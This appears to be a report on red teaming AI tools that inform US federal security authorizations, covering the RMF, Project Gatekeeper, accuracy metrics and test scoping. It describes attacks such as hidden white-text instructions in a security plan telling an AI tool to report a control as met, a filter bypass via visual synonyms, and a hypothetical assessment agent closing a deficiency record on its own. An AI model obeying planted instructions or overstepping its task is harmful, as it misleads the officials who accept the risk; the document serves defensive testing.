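# Red teaming AI tools that inform security authorization decisions

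## Security authorization and the AI tools that now inform it

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a senior official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running an information system. Every US federal system needs one before it goes into use. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces this requirement to the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), under which agencies must run security programs based on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An authorization covers a system as particular people use it for a particular mission, so the same software currently needs another authorization when it is used for a different mission elsewhere in government.

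Officials who authorize systems seldom examine them firsthand. They rely on documents, scans and findings prepared by others, and some of these now come from AI tools. An assessment tool is an AI system whose output informs an authorization decision. If such a tool wrongly reports that a safeguard works, the official unknowingly accepts a risk. AI red teaming is structured testing that looks for an AI system's flaws by acting as an adversary would. It is one way to learn how an assessment tool fails before anyone relies on it.

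### The Risk Management Framework

Agencies authorize systems through the seven steps of NIST's Risk Management Framework, described in NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016). The organization prepares by settling its policies and responsibilities, categorizes the system by the impact a failure would have, and uses that category to guide its selection of controls. A control is a security requirement, such as locking an account after repeated failed logins, and usually comes from NIST's SP 800-53 catalog. The catalog holds more than 1,000 controls, and Carroll puts the usual baseline for military and intelligence systems at several hundred. Engineers implement the controls and document how they did it. Assessors check that each control is in place and has the intended effect, a senior official decides whether to authorize the system, and monitoring continues for as long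 as the system runs.

Software designed for a platform that the government has already authorized can inherit more than 80 percent of its security controls from that platform, including firewalls, logging and identity management. The assessor, whether a person or an AI tool, then has to work out which party is responsible for each requirement.

Most of the work falls to three roles. The system owner is responsible for the system, gathers the evidence and submits it. The control assessor, who may be an independent contractor, tests the controls and writes the findings. The authorizing official is the government official who accepts the risk and signs the authorization. NIST's guide to the authorize step (2021) requires the owner and the authorizing official to be separate people, so that nobody approves their own system. The authorizing official may delegate to a designated representative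 every duty except accepting the risk. An AI tool can therefore do any amount of the preparatory work without formally changing who decides.

The official receives the package, which contains the documents, scans and findings submitted in support of an authorization. Its core is the security and privacy plans, which describe the controls; the assessment reports, which record the findings; and the plan of action and milestones, which lists deficiencies to fix, with resources and dates. It often includes an executive summary. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (December 2018), the framework's full text, has rules for what happens when an assessor finds a deficiency. The owner may rebut the finding in an addendum, but the finding itself stays unchanged. If the owner repairs the control, the assessor tests it again and adds the new result beside the old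 one. Deficiencies that remain go into the plan of action, or the authorizing official accepts them as residual risk.

All of these steps start from a finding that a control is unmet. If the tool reports an unmet control as met, an error called a false pass, the plan of action has no entry for it, the official sees no residual risk to weigh, and the owner has no reason to object. In the opposite error, a false alarm, the tool reports a met control as unmet. The owner has every reason to contest a false alarm because it wastes time and money. The process therefore corrects false alarms much more readily than false passes, whether a person or a tool makes them.

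Workload adds to the problem. According to Carroll, an authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff, so officials come to judge the rigor behind documents by whether they are complete and look familiar. Assessors often lack expertise in the technology they assess, and the result can be what she calls "compliance theater", in which checklists are completed but nobody has understood the risks. An AI tool might supply some of the missing expertise. But a tool that writes fluent, complete documentation for every applicant also removes the only sign of rigor, albeit a weak one, that overworked officials had been using.

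### One-time and continuous authorization

A traditional ATO expires after up to three years, and a program without assured funding may get only one. The weakness of a fixed-term approval is that software changes with every patch. Katie Arrington, then acting chief information officer of the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025), complained of the ATO: "Everything is like a snapshot in time, it's a static moment."

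NIST's alternative to an approval with an end date is ongoing authorization, in which the official sets how often to review the system. This requires monitoring mature enough to supply the needed information through automated reports. At each review, the official either acknowledges that the risk is still acceptable or calls for further action, up to a full denial. The official remains accountable throughout, as under a dated approval.

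Under the Pentagon's continuous authorization, an official can approve a software development pipeline, the automated sequence of checks that code passes through before use, instead of approving each update. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained such an authorization in 2018, so updates that passed the checks could go live without a new one. Pentagon-wide criteria followed in 2024, requiring continuous monitoring, active cyber defense and DevSecOps, a way of building software in which security checks accompany every release. In September 2025 a Department of War press release announced a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct with five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations), in which automated monitoring starts at deployment. Continuous monitoring has been a formal requirement since 2014, but Carroll finds that programs rarely achieve it and that officials fall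 back on approvals of one to three years.

When an AI tool makes a mistake under a one-time approval, the mistake enters one authorization package, and people have some weeks to notice it. Under continuous approval, the same tool may check each code change before it reaches the live system, while the official watches a dashboard based partly on the tool's own output.

### What assessment tools do

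The work divides into four tasks, though one product may perform several of them.

Some tools use configuration data and project records to draft the description of how a system meets each control. A practitioner told Carroll that AI already does this from knowledge bases of project data. These tools typically fail by confidently describing a control that the system does not have.

Other tools check evidence against controls. They take the text of a requirement and the vendor's evidence and return a finding of met or unmet, usually with a reason. This is the closest to the human assessor's job, and a wrong finding is itself a false pass or a false alarm.

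Code scanning predates language models, and much of it still doesn't use them. *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours* (Wills, 2026) describes an Army Cyber Command pipeline, not presented as AI, whose automated assessment takes about five minutes. With the pipeline, approval time fell from seven months to an average of two hours, and an officer who leads research there said that software with all green lights is "trusted to be secure enough for deployment to most Army systems". An authorization decision can thus rest almost entirely on a scan result, which makes the reliability of any language model that contributes to the scan more important.

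The remaining tools summarize a package for the official, rank its risks, recommend a decision, or monitor a running system for changes that deserve attention. Their errors are often omissions. For example, every sentence in a summary may be accurate, but the summary may still leave out a finding that would have changed the official's mind.

In 2018, NIST encouraged automating most of this work but acknowledged that some controls are not suited to it. The Pentagon has since begun to set rules for AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, under which AI-generated code counts as unverified input and people must review any AI-generated change to security-critical functions. Software teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, and include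 that record in the evidence package. A red team can use this record to identify the model to test. However, the rules MeriTalk describes apply to software and its tests, not to AI-written claims that a control works.

### Project Gatekeeper

The Army launched Project Gatekeeper on 23 October 2026. Vendors submit code and containerized applications (software bundled with everything it needs to run) to isolated test environments. The platform scans the code for vulnerabilities, checks it against security requirements and gives guidance on fixes in near-real time, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. It also generates standardized compliance documents for authorizing officials. The Army wants evaluations to take minutes; the earlier process took six to eight months or longer for some vendors. Staffing is part of the motive; Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information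 officer, said that vendors' requests exceed what his staff can handle, according to GovCIO Media's *Army is Launching AI-Powered, Commercial-Facing DevSecOps Platform*.

It is unclear how much of Gatekeeper's output comes from AI. MeriTalk's launch story mentions automated scanning but not AI. Accounts from before the launch are more explicit. MeriTalk's *Army to Launch AI-Powered Project Gatekeeper This Week* describes AI-enabled tools that scan the code, identify vulnerabilities and generate the documents. According to MeriTalk, Chiulli told a conference in September that vendors would bring their own access keys for commercial frontier models, the most capable on the market. AI's role matters because a conventional scanner applies fixed rules, while a language model can also respond to sentences that someone has left in the files. If vendors choose the model as well as pay for it, Gatekeeper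 is in effect a different tool for each model, and vendors seeking authorization select the tool that evaluates them.

Accounts also differ on who may use the platform. MeriTalk reported in October that a vendor must first find an Army customer with a need for the product. The Vanguard USA's *Army Project Gatekeeper aims to clear vendor code in minutes*, which relays a Breaking Defense story, reports that companies can test software without a contract or sponsor. Both may be right if testing is open to companies without a customer but authorization requires one. At launch a vendor needed a Pentagon access card, and the Army planned to open the platform through Login.gov, the government's public sign-in service. Companies whose software fails receive a detailed explanation and can correct and resubmit it. This process helps honest developers, but it would equally help a dishonest one learn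 by trial what gets through.

Authorizing officials still make the final decision and accept the risk. But Chiulli describes success as a company getting "the green check mark from our pipeline that says you are good to go". An official with a long queue may come to treat that check mark as the authorization itself, and the documents he or she would consult before disagreeing come from the same platform.

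### The Pentagon's agent pilot and FedRAMP 20x

The Pentagon is also piloting AI agents, systems that carry out multistep tasks with little supervision, for parts of the authorization process. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said an ATO can take as long as two years and that generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks for which people now type out long documents. So far this is mainly a drafting tool, and nothing in Stanley's account moves the decision away from the authorizing official. He gave no results from the pilots. He said his office's general approach to new technology is to get a product to 80 percent, find out what is broken and fix it. That works when users notice the faults, but a false statement about a control can go unnoticed in a package for years because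 it doesn't inconvenience anyone.

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, assesses unclassified cloud services once so that many agencies can reuse the result. Its new track, FedRAMP 20x, measures a product's security through outcome metrics called Key Security Indicators instead of the narrative descriptions the older process relied on. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported on 3 November 2026 that the AI company Perplexity had earned the first certification under the full new rules at Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level. Seven products held the entry-level Class A, and nearly 100 more had started the process.

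There is little evidence of AI's role in these reviews. Carroll lists AI-assisted assessment among the program's aims, along with machine-readable documents and automated checks of evidence, but Will credits the metrics and does not mention an AI reviewer. With or without AI, the reviews produce a certification that agencies draw on, and each agency's own official must still authorize the use of the service. Because the program is designed for agencies to reuse assessments, a service that passes one by mistake may be wrongly trusted by hundreds of agencies.

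### AI red teaming

Red teaming comes from the military. In Cold War exercises, a red team of American officers played the Soviet side and tried to defeat their colleagues' plans. Computer security specialists adopted the practice. With the owner's permission, they attack a network as a real intruder would, while defenders try to detect and stop them. In 1997, a National Security Agency red team did this to the Pentagon's networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver.

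AI developers later adopted the term "red teaming" and broadened its meaning. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers since it released the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The paper cites the definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the definition is still serviceable. The flaws it lists include harmful outputs and unforeseen behavior, so a tester can find a flaw in an AI system without breaking into anything.

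Testers of OpenAI's models have found both failures that require someone seeking a forbidden result and failures that can occur in ordinary use. Testers of DALL-E could get past its filter on sexual images by describing the forbidden content with visual synonyms, which are harmless words for things that look alike. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found instances in which the model answered in an imitation of the user's voice, although nobody had intended it.

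The same division applies to assessment tools. A functional exploit is an input or action that makes the tool do something it should not, such as pass a faulty system. For example, a vendor's employee puts white text on a white page of the security plan, telling any AI tool that reads it to report the encryption control as met. A human reviewer doesn't see the text, but the tool reads it and follows the instruction. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that hide instructions in the material a tool reads.

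A systemic harmful output is a harmful error that recurs across cases without any attacker. Suppose a tool accepts a written policy as proof of practice. One vendor's policy requires administrators to close the accounts of departing staff within a day. The tool reports the control as met, although the account list in the same package includes people who left months ago. It will make the same mistake with the next vendor. A vendor who notices this error can turn it into an exploit by submitting well-written policies in place of working controls.

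"AI red teaming" can mean attacking an AI tool to test it, or using AI agents to attack some other system. The Army has a platform for the first kind, the Army Responsible-AI Guardrail Utility System, which stress-tests AI models, according to the U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* (2026). Carroll proposes budgeting for the second kind, with agents that probe government systems continuously. The two overlap when AI helps to attack an assessment tool. Ahmad and colleagues list automated generation of test prompts among the emerging methods of red teaming, alongside manual work and mixtures of both. They also overlap when agents attack a government system and their report goes into its authorization package, because the agents are then an assessment tool and their report can be wrong like any other.

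### A package of 300 controls

In a hypothetical case, a vendor that wants an agency to use its software submits a package covering 300 controls. For each control, the agency's AI tool receives the requirement and the vendor's evidence, and returns a finding of met or unmet with a short reason. A human assessor reviews the findings, and the authorizing official reads the report and decides whether to authorize the software.

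Careful specialists with ample time have independently established that 270 of the controls are met and 30 are not. The tool has no access to their answers. A false pass can occur only among the 30 unmet controls, and a false alarm only among the 270 that are met. If the tool reports 24 of the 30 as unmet, the other 6 are false passes, and the official sees them reported as met.

The controls also differ in importance. One of the 30 may concern an overdue training record and another an administrator account that anyone on the internet can reach. Each counts as one unmet control, but only the exposed account would help an adversary. The vendor, which wants the authorization, also wrote or selected nearly all the evidence.

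## What conventional validation shows and what it misses

Before using a tool like the one in this example, an agency would normally assess the security of the system that hosts it, try to break into that system, confirm that the product meets its specification, and compare the tool's findings with experts' findings. All of these checks catch real faults, but only the comparison with experts tests whether the findings are right, and it usually relies on evidence that wasn't written to mislead the tool.

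### Checks on the system around the model

An assessment tool is an information system and needs its own authorization. The Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) divides an AI system into a model and the infrastructure that hosts it. The infrastructure goes through the ordinary Risk Management Framework. The model gets a narrower cybersecurity assessment, whose results are added to the infrastructure's authorization package. Assessors check who can access the model and its data, whether anyone could alter them, and where the components came from. If scans find high or critical vulnerabilities, administrators fix them and the developers retest the model, because repairs to the host can affect how the model performs.

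A good result means that outsiders would have trouble stealing vendors' submissions or swapping the model for another. It doesn't show whether the tool can distinguish a working control from a broken one. The Pentagon acknowledges this limit in its guide, which sets no performance expectations for AI systems and refers readers to a separate toolkit. The guide does call for developers to test the model's performance and put the results in the package, so the authorizing official should see some evidence of accuracy but has no figure in the guide to compare it with.

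In a penetration test, specialists attack the running system with its owner's permission. They might find that one vendor can open another's package, a flaw that a document review could easily miss. *AI Red Teaming*, by Spring and Bawa, two officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reports that the agency had begun to receive requests for such tests of language models by late 2024. Testers usually try to gain unauthorized access, but a vendor who wants a false pass doesn't need it. The vendor is an authorized user, and the tool is built to read what vendors upload, so a security plan with hidden instructions passes through the login page and the firewall like any other file. Testers who add such files to their scope have begun to red team the tool.

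Acceptance testing confirms that a product does what the buyer specified. An assessment tool, for example, should open every permitted file type, return a finding for each control and cite only controls that exist. Failures in these functions can do real damage. In a University of Washington master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Bhaladhare (2026) tested an AI tool that scores evidence from 0 to 5. Word files at first reached the model as unreadable binary data, and three well-documented controls scored no higher than 2. With the files readable, those controls merited scores of 3, 3 and 4.

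But a correctly formatted finding can still be wrong. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) compared an automated release check for a language-model application with the judgments of two people. The check covered factors such as response time and whether answers came with evidence. It agreed with one reviewer 66.7 percent of the time and with the other 63.3 percent, and the second rate was no better than chance. The check caught faults that a reader of the answers would miss, but it was a poor guide to whether people would find the answers good. The application was unrelated to security authorization.

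### Accuracy and the base rate

Testers measure a tool's accuracy by giving it cases that experts have already answered and counting the matches. The Army has published one such figure for AI Flow, a tool that helps Army systems move to zero trust. This security approach authenticates every user and device instead of trusting those already inside the network. AI Flow's developers spent five months matching 91 zero trust activities to the individual test items of the Risk Management Framework. The tool reads a system's existing test results and works out how far the system has progressed toward zero trust. *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (Hochenberg, 2026) reports that in a pilot on the Army Food Management Information System, AI Flow took about five minutes, compared with a week for a human expert, and was 89 percent accurate.

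That is a large saving of time, but the accuracy figure is hard to interpret. It comes from one system, and Hochenberg does not report how many items were checked or what standard they were checked against, which may have been the expert's own review. He also does not separate false passes from false alarms. The distinction matters because AI Flow uses one agent to check compliance and a second to investigate only where the first has found a system noncompliant, so false alarms get a second look but false passes do not. The tool also relies on earlier assessors' test results as evidence, so it inherits their errors.

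How good 89 percent accuracy is depends on the base rate, here the share of controls that are actually unmet. In the hypothetical package, 30 of the 300 controls are unmet, so a tool that answered "met" every time would be right about the other 270 and score 90 percent. A tool with 89 percent accuracy makes 33 errors. These can be 3 false passes and 30 false alarms, in which case the tool has caught 27 of the 30 unmet controls and wasted some of the vendor's time. Accuracy would also be 89 percent with 30 false passes and 3 false alarms, but the tool would then have missed every unmet control and flagged only three controls that were met.

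The table compares these tools, with a further one, C, for contrast.

| Tool | False passes | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 30 | 0 | 90.0% | 50.0% | 0.00 |
| A | 3 | 30 | 89.0% | 89.4% | 0.56 |
| B | 30 | 3 | 89.0% | 49.4% | −0.02 |
| C | 15 | 5 | 93.3% | 74.1% | 0.57 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unmet controls that the tool reports as unmet and the share of met controls that it reports as met. A tool that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent, regardless of how many controls are unmet.

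Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Tool A reports 57 controls (19 percent) as unmet, while the experts found 10 percent unmet. Two parties answering at random in those proportions would agree on 0.19 × 0.10 + 0.81 × 0.90 = 0.748 of the controls. Observed agreement is 0.89, so kappa is 0.142 / 0.252, or about 0.56.

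Both measures show that tool B performs poorly. Kappa does not separate A from C, even though C misses half the unmet controls and A misses only a tenth. C also has the highest accuracy of the four. It scores well because it raises few false alarms, which helps vendors but does little for the official who has to accept the risk. Neither measure shows how many unmet controls a tool misses, so an agency that wants that number has to ask for it.

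Some researchers report measures that correct for the base rate. *ReCon* (2026) tested eight small language models on auditing policy evidence against 93 controls from ISO 27002, an international security standard. The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 75.0 percent and a kappa of 0.528, while four scored below 60 percent on balanced accuracy. Plain accuracy alone would not have shown how close the worst of them came to guessing. These models are much weaker than the leading commercial ones, so their scores don't show how well a tool built on a frontier model would perform.

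### Where the right answers come from

The most detailed study of NIST controls is Saha and Shukla's *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (2026). Their method, PACE, retrieves the passages of an organization's policies that bear on a control. A language model then judges whether the policies cover the control fully, partly or not at all. They tested PACE on 1,007 controls from the SP 800-53 catalog and the real policies of two organizations, about 350 to 400 pages each. To create the answer key, two security researchers independently labeled every control for both organizations, then resolved their disagreements. Their initial agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76 for one organization and 0.71 for the other.

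PACE reached F1 scores of 88.54 and 82.31 percent with the best of the eight models tested. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the tool's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. A tool needs both to be high to score well. Saha and Shukla use three labels, and their figures appear to be averages over the three.

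F1 depends on which answer counts as positive. If "unmet" is the positive answer, tool A in the table has an F1 of 62 percent and tool B, which misses every unmet case, has 0. If "met" is the positive answer, A has 93.6 percent and B has 94.2 percent, and a vendor could truthfully quote only these higher figures.

PACE's accuracy was 90.67 percent for the first organization (94 wrong labels) and 84.91 percent for the second (152 wrong labels). Most of the stronger models' errors were between neighboring labels, such as full and partial coverage. Saha and Shukla point out that neither accuracy nor F1 shows whether such errors overstate or understate coverage, and they recommend particular attention to overstatements, which create false assurance.

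Only 10.9 percent of the controls in this study were fully covered at the first organization, and 12.9 percent at the second. A tool that never reported full coverage would have correctly classified controls as fully covered or not 89 percent of the time at the first organization. An agency whose vendors meet most of their controls can't assume that PACE would be as accurate on their packages.

A larger limitation, which Saha and Shukla stress, is that the study covers only written policy, not whether anyone follows it. A tool could get every label right and still wrongly treat a written policy as proof that people follow it.

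Muth and Margraf (2026) came closer to that question in *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*. They gave AI agents the documents of RecPlast, a model company for which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has published a complete worked assessment. The agents did well at listing the company's components and matching them to the right sets of requirements. They did less well at determining how much protection each component needed and whether the company had implemented each requirement. Muth and Margraf note that errors in that last step mark known vulnerabilities as resolved. The official answer key is an unusual advantage, but it describes an idealized company whose documents are tidier than most real packages.

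Bhaladhare's thesis used only invented evidence. The tool scored 30 controls for each of three fictional deployments, 90 scores in all, and two people independently scored the same evidence. The main result is 81.1 percent agreement between the tool and the human consensus, compared with 72.2 percent between the two people. The tool therefore appears to agree with people more than they agree with each other.

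The two percentages use different standards. The tool "agreed" if its score was within half a point of the average of the two human scores, while the 72.2 percent for the two people appears to count only identical scores. The two people gave the same score in 65 of the 90 cases and differed by more than one point in only 2, so they were presumably one point apart in the other 23. In those 23 cases, each person's score would be half a point from the average, so each person would meet the tool's standard in 88 of 90 cases, or 97.8 percent. This comparison favors the people, since each one's score makes up half the average, but it removes any suggestion that the tool outperformed them.

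There are other reasons to be cautious about the study and to read its 81.1 percent figure as approximate. Both assessors knew the researcher and had seen the score ranges she expected, though not the tool's scores. The thesis also reports that every control in its third deployment scored 4 or 5, but elsewhere gives three of them a score of 1.

The individual disagreements are more informative than the total. For one privacy control, Bhaladhare deliberately submitted the wrong kind of document. The tool scored the control 3, and both people scored it 2. For two other controls, the only evidence was an unsupported statement that the work had been done. The tool scored each of these 1, and both people scored each 3. Bhaladhare counts this as a disagreement to fix, but an agency worried about false passes might prefer the tool's lower scores, because matching the experts is only desirable where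 the experts are right.

Some tasks have no accepted answer. *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Voicu, 2026), an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, covers mapping one framework's controls to another's categories, which often has no authoritative answer key. Voicu warns that when most controls fall into one category, a mapping can have 85 percent accuracy but a kappa of only 0.4. She proposes five tests instead, which she demonstrated on 20 controls.

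The model did very well on the usual tests. Its agreement with a human expert, measured by kappa, was 0.847, and it broke none of 82 rules about valid categories. It then failed a test of minimal pairs, which are descriptions that share most of their words but differ in one respect that should change the answer. In each pair, one control assessed a threat and the other resisted it. The model told them apart in 3 of 8 pairs. Eight pairs is a small sample, and putting a control in the wrong category is less serious than passing a broken one. Still, the high kappa did not reveal the weakness, which appeared only when somebody wrote cases to look for it.

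An average can hide subjects on which a tool performs poorly in the same way. *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026) had language models audit automated software workflows against a checklist. Agreement was 91 percent on whether workflows were modular, but 55 percent on security.

### A submitter who adapts

In all of these studies, nobody revised the evidence in response to the tool's findings, but real vendors do. For example, when a company's software fails, Project Gatekeeper gives the company a detailed explanation and lets it resubmit. A score on a fixed test set estimates how often a tool errs on cases like those in the set, but a vendor seeking a false pass will look for cases unlike them.

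Repeated submissions raise the chance of a false pass, even if the vendor learns nothing from each failure. Suppose a tool catches 90 percent of unmet controls in testing, and a vendor with one unmet control rewrites its evidence and resubmits after each failure. If each version had an independent one-in-ten chance of a false pass, the probability of at least one in ten submissions would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Real attempts aren't independent. The tool might reject every version of the evidence for a badly broken control, or its explanations might help the vendor improve each attempt. But wording does affect these models' answers. In Voicu's demonstration, rephrasing a control without changing its meaning altered the model's answer about one time in five.

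Bhaladhare describes two ways an organization could benefit from choosing which evidence to submit, without hiding any instructions in it. It could submit many procedurally correct documents with little substance, which might earn a higher score than its practices deserve. It could also withhold incident reports or its own red team's findings. A fixed test set contains only the evidence its author included, so it reveals little about how a tool responds when an organization deliberately leaves out the most important document.

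Adding known attacks to the test set helps, and an agency should keep them there to confirm that old weaknesses stay fixed. But a developer can tune a tool to resist those particular attacks, and the vendor can invent others. In the red-teaming competitions covered on the *CAISI Research Blog*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, participants compete to develop new attacks against AI models and their defenses. The results depend on what motivated people can find, which is closer to an agency's actual exposure than a fixed set of known attacks.

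### Outputs that vary and models that change

A language model may return different results when given the same file twice, whereas a conventional scanner will normally return the same one. If a tool reports an exposed administrator account in four runs out of five, a single test will probably show it catching the fault, but it will still miss about one in five vendors that have it. Bhaladhare ran each deployment once, so the thesis doesn't show how much its scores would change on a second run. Saha and Shukla set their models to vary as little as possible, which makes the comparison cleaner but may not match the settings in an agency's product.

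The reasons a tool gives can vary too. *The Stability Trap* (2026) argues that regulated work needs both the verdict and its justification to be stable. If a tool correctly reports a control as unmet every time but gives a different reason each time, it scores perfectly on accuracy without showing the system owner what to repair.

An accuracy figure also applies only to a particular model in a particular setup. For Saha and Shukla's first organization, the same procedure produced an F1 of 88.54 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 71.49 with GPT-4o-mini and 32.49 with a small DeepSeek model. The way they used the model mattered as much. When they gave it the policies and the control together, without a separate search for relevant passages, the F1 was only 50.52 percent. All the hosted models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better, but an agency would have to measure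 that for itself. If vendors bring their own models to Gatekeeper, a result for one vendor's model may not hold for another's. A supplier's update can also change the model without the agency's decision.

### CISA's case for ordinary software testing

Spring and Bawa argue that AI testing still belongs within the testing, evaluation, verification and validation that engineers have applied to software for more than four decades, rather than in a regime of its own. They define AI red teaming as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security, and treat it as one part of AI testing.

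The paper gives counterexamples to three claims that AI differs from other software. The first claim is that AI brings new dangers to safety. The counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. The fault was a race condition, in which operations run in the wrong order, and such faults are notoriously hard to reproduce. The second claim is that only AI needs testing for reliability in unfamiliar situations, but automatic brakes must also cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. The third claim concerns unpredictability. The counterexample is a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX, in which changing a byte or so of network input could give an attacker control of the machine.

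In its 2024 memo *AI Red Teaming*, the nonprofit research organization MITRE calls AI systems "uniquely vulnerable to novel threats" and urges recurring red teaming. MITRE and CISA's officials disagree mostly about how new the problem is. The officials accept that AI requires some adaptation and regard red teaming as a foundation of safety and security evaluation, and MITRE does not propose dropping other tests.

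Spring and Bawa make the stronger case on the organizational question. A separate process would duplicate work, and it could let a team spend weeks writing deceptive Word documents for a tool that cannot open them. Their examples are less convincing as a guide to technique. Engineers who fix a race condition can identify the faulty code and explain why the repair works. A developer who stops a language model from following one hidden instruction usually cannot give a comparable explanation of why the fix would work against the next one, so testers have to keep trying variations.

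An assessment tool needs testers who write submissions intended to obtain a false pass and who submit them more than once. Their findings can go into the tool's own authorization package beside the scans and the accuracy results, since the Pentagon's guide already asks for the model's test results there. The official still needs those other results, because a tool that resists every deceptive document may still be running on a server with a default password.

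## Setting the scope of the test

Testers could write deceptive submissions indefinitely, so the agency has to decide beforehand which failures matter, who might cause them, which parts of the system the testers may attack and when testing stops. These decisions set the scope of the test and limit the conclusions that the results can support. For example, if the testers could not alter the tool's reference material, finding no failures is no evidence that the tool would withstand such changes.

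FedRAMP prescribes much of the scope for penetration tests of cloud services. Its guidance includes mandatory lines of attack, such as one customer attacking another, and a template for the rules of engagement, the written limits on what testers may do. The scope of AI red teaming is less settled. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) compared public accounts of six exercises, on models including GPT-4 and Claude, and noted that industry teams do not disclose all their methods. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites that study as evidence that the field lacks agreement on scope, structure and criteria. An agency testing an assessment tool will therefore have to write most of the scope itself.

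### The decision and the worst error

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to start with the harm that could result from real use and work backwards to how someone could cause it. A list of known attacks is a poorer starting point because it doesn't reflect what the product is for. The same language model can help a novelist or summarize patient records, and its mistakes do far more harm in the clinic.

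Scoping a test of an assessment tool starts with the decision that the tool's output informs. An official may rely on the tool when deciding whether to authorize a system. An assessor may use it to choose which of 300 controls to examine by hand, in which case nobody examines a control that the tool wrongly passes. A vendor may use it only to find faults before submitting a system, in which case a false pass does less harm because a proper assessment follows.

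How far an error can spread also matters. According to the officer Wills quotes, approvals from Army Cyber Command's pipeline count "at any classification level", so one false pass could put faulty software on a classified network. A mistaken authorization by one office can also lead another to trust a company. The Vanguard USA reports that Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, said Army organizations often won't talk to a company until it has a "golden ATO" from somewhere else.

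The worst error will usually be wrongly passing a control whose failure would let an adversary into the system. The other main candidate is disclosing one vendor's package to another, because packages list unfixed weaknesses and could directly help an attacker. An agency can test for both, but it should decide which takes priority if time runs short.

Testers then need a statement they can check. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, reject goals such as "the system should be safe" as too vague. In their example, an AI assistant that sorts security alerts must never downgrade or close a high-severity incident without an analyst's confirmation. A comparable rule for an assessment tool is that it must never report a high-impact control as met when the package has no evidence that the control works. Majumdar and colleagues likewise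 want the people responsible for a system to state what they cannot allow it to do, because this often exposes unnoticed assumptions.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a failure even when a person takes the final action, provided the AI's output materially shaped that person's judgment. Most serious failures of an assessment tool fit this description because an official signs the authorization. Testers therefore need to check whether a false finding reaches the report that the official reads. If the assessor catches it every time, the authorization process still works despite the tool's fault.

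The sources disagree about whether to test for failures that nobody intends. Allahbakhsh and colleagues reserve the word "penetration" for failures that an adversary can feasibly induce, which stops testers from presenting every model error as a successful attack. Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users who run into failures by accident, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider harmful content probably worse when a user encounters it this way than when an attacker obtains it. The narrow definition is useful for counting exploits, but a test limited to it would miss errors such as accepting written policies as proof of practice. The agency should test for both functional exploits and systemic harmful outputs and count them separately.

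### Where the boundary goes

Under section 4.1 of the Pentagon's tailoring guide, authorization is based on the system's boundary. Only the infrastructure needs an authorization to operate (ATO), and assessors add evidence about the model, including change records and acquisition documents. If the system exchanges data with other systems outside the boundary, an interconnection security agreement must set out how it does so, and the organization should evaluate the data streams the AI depends on.

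The authorization boundary gives a red team a good inventory of components and owners, but it is too narrow to define the scope of the test. The vendor's documents originate outside the boundary, and the person who reviews the findings isn't a component. The test should cover every step from the vendor's documents to the official's signature.

In the 300-control example, the scope starts with the exact version of the model and its settings. It also includes the prompts, which are the standing instructions and the template that combines each control with the vendor's evidence. If the template doesn't mark which words came from the vendor, the model has little to help it tell evidence from instructions. The scope also includes the retrieval store, the searchable collection from which the tool draws passages, perhaps from agency guidance and earlier packages. Testers need to know who can add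 to or edit the store, and whether a search on one vendor's behalf can return another's files.

The AI tool may also be connected to a file converter, a code scanner or a system that tracks deficiencies. If it can act, the scope has to include its actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes tests of what a model writes from tests of what an agent does, since an agent can give a polite answer while leaking data through a connected tool. An assessment agent could similarly write a correct finding and then close the deficiency's record.

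The last parts of the scope are the interface and the human reviewer. A page that reduces 300 findings to one green mark can hide caveats in the tool's explanations. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a nonprofit software security community, treats human oversight as something attackers can exploit through false urgency, confusion or the fatigue of approving too many items.

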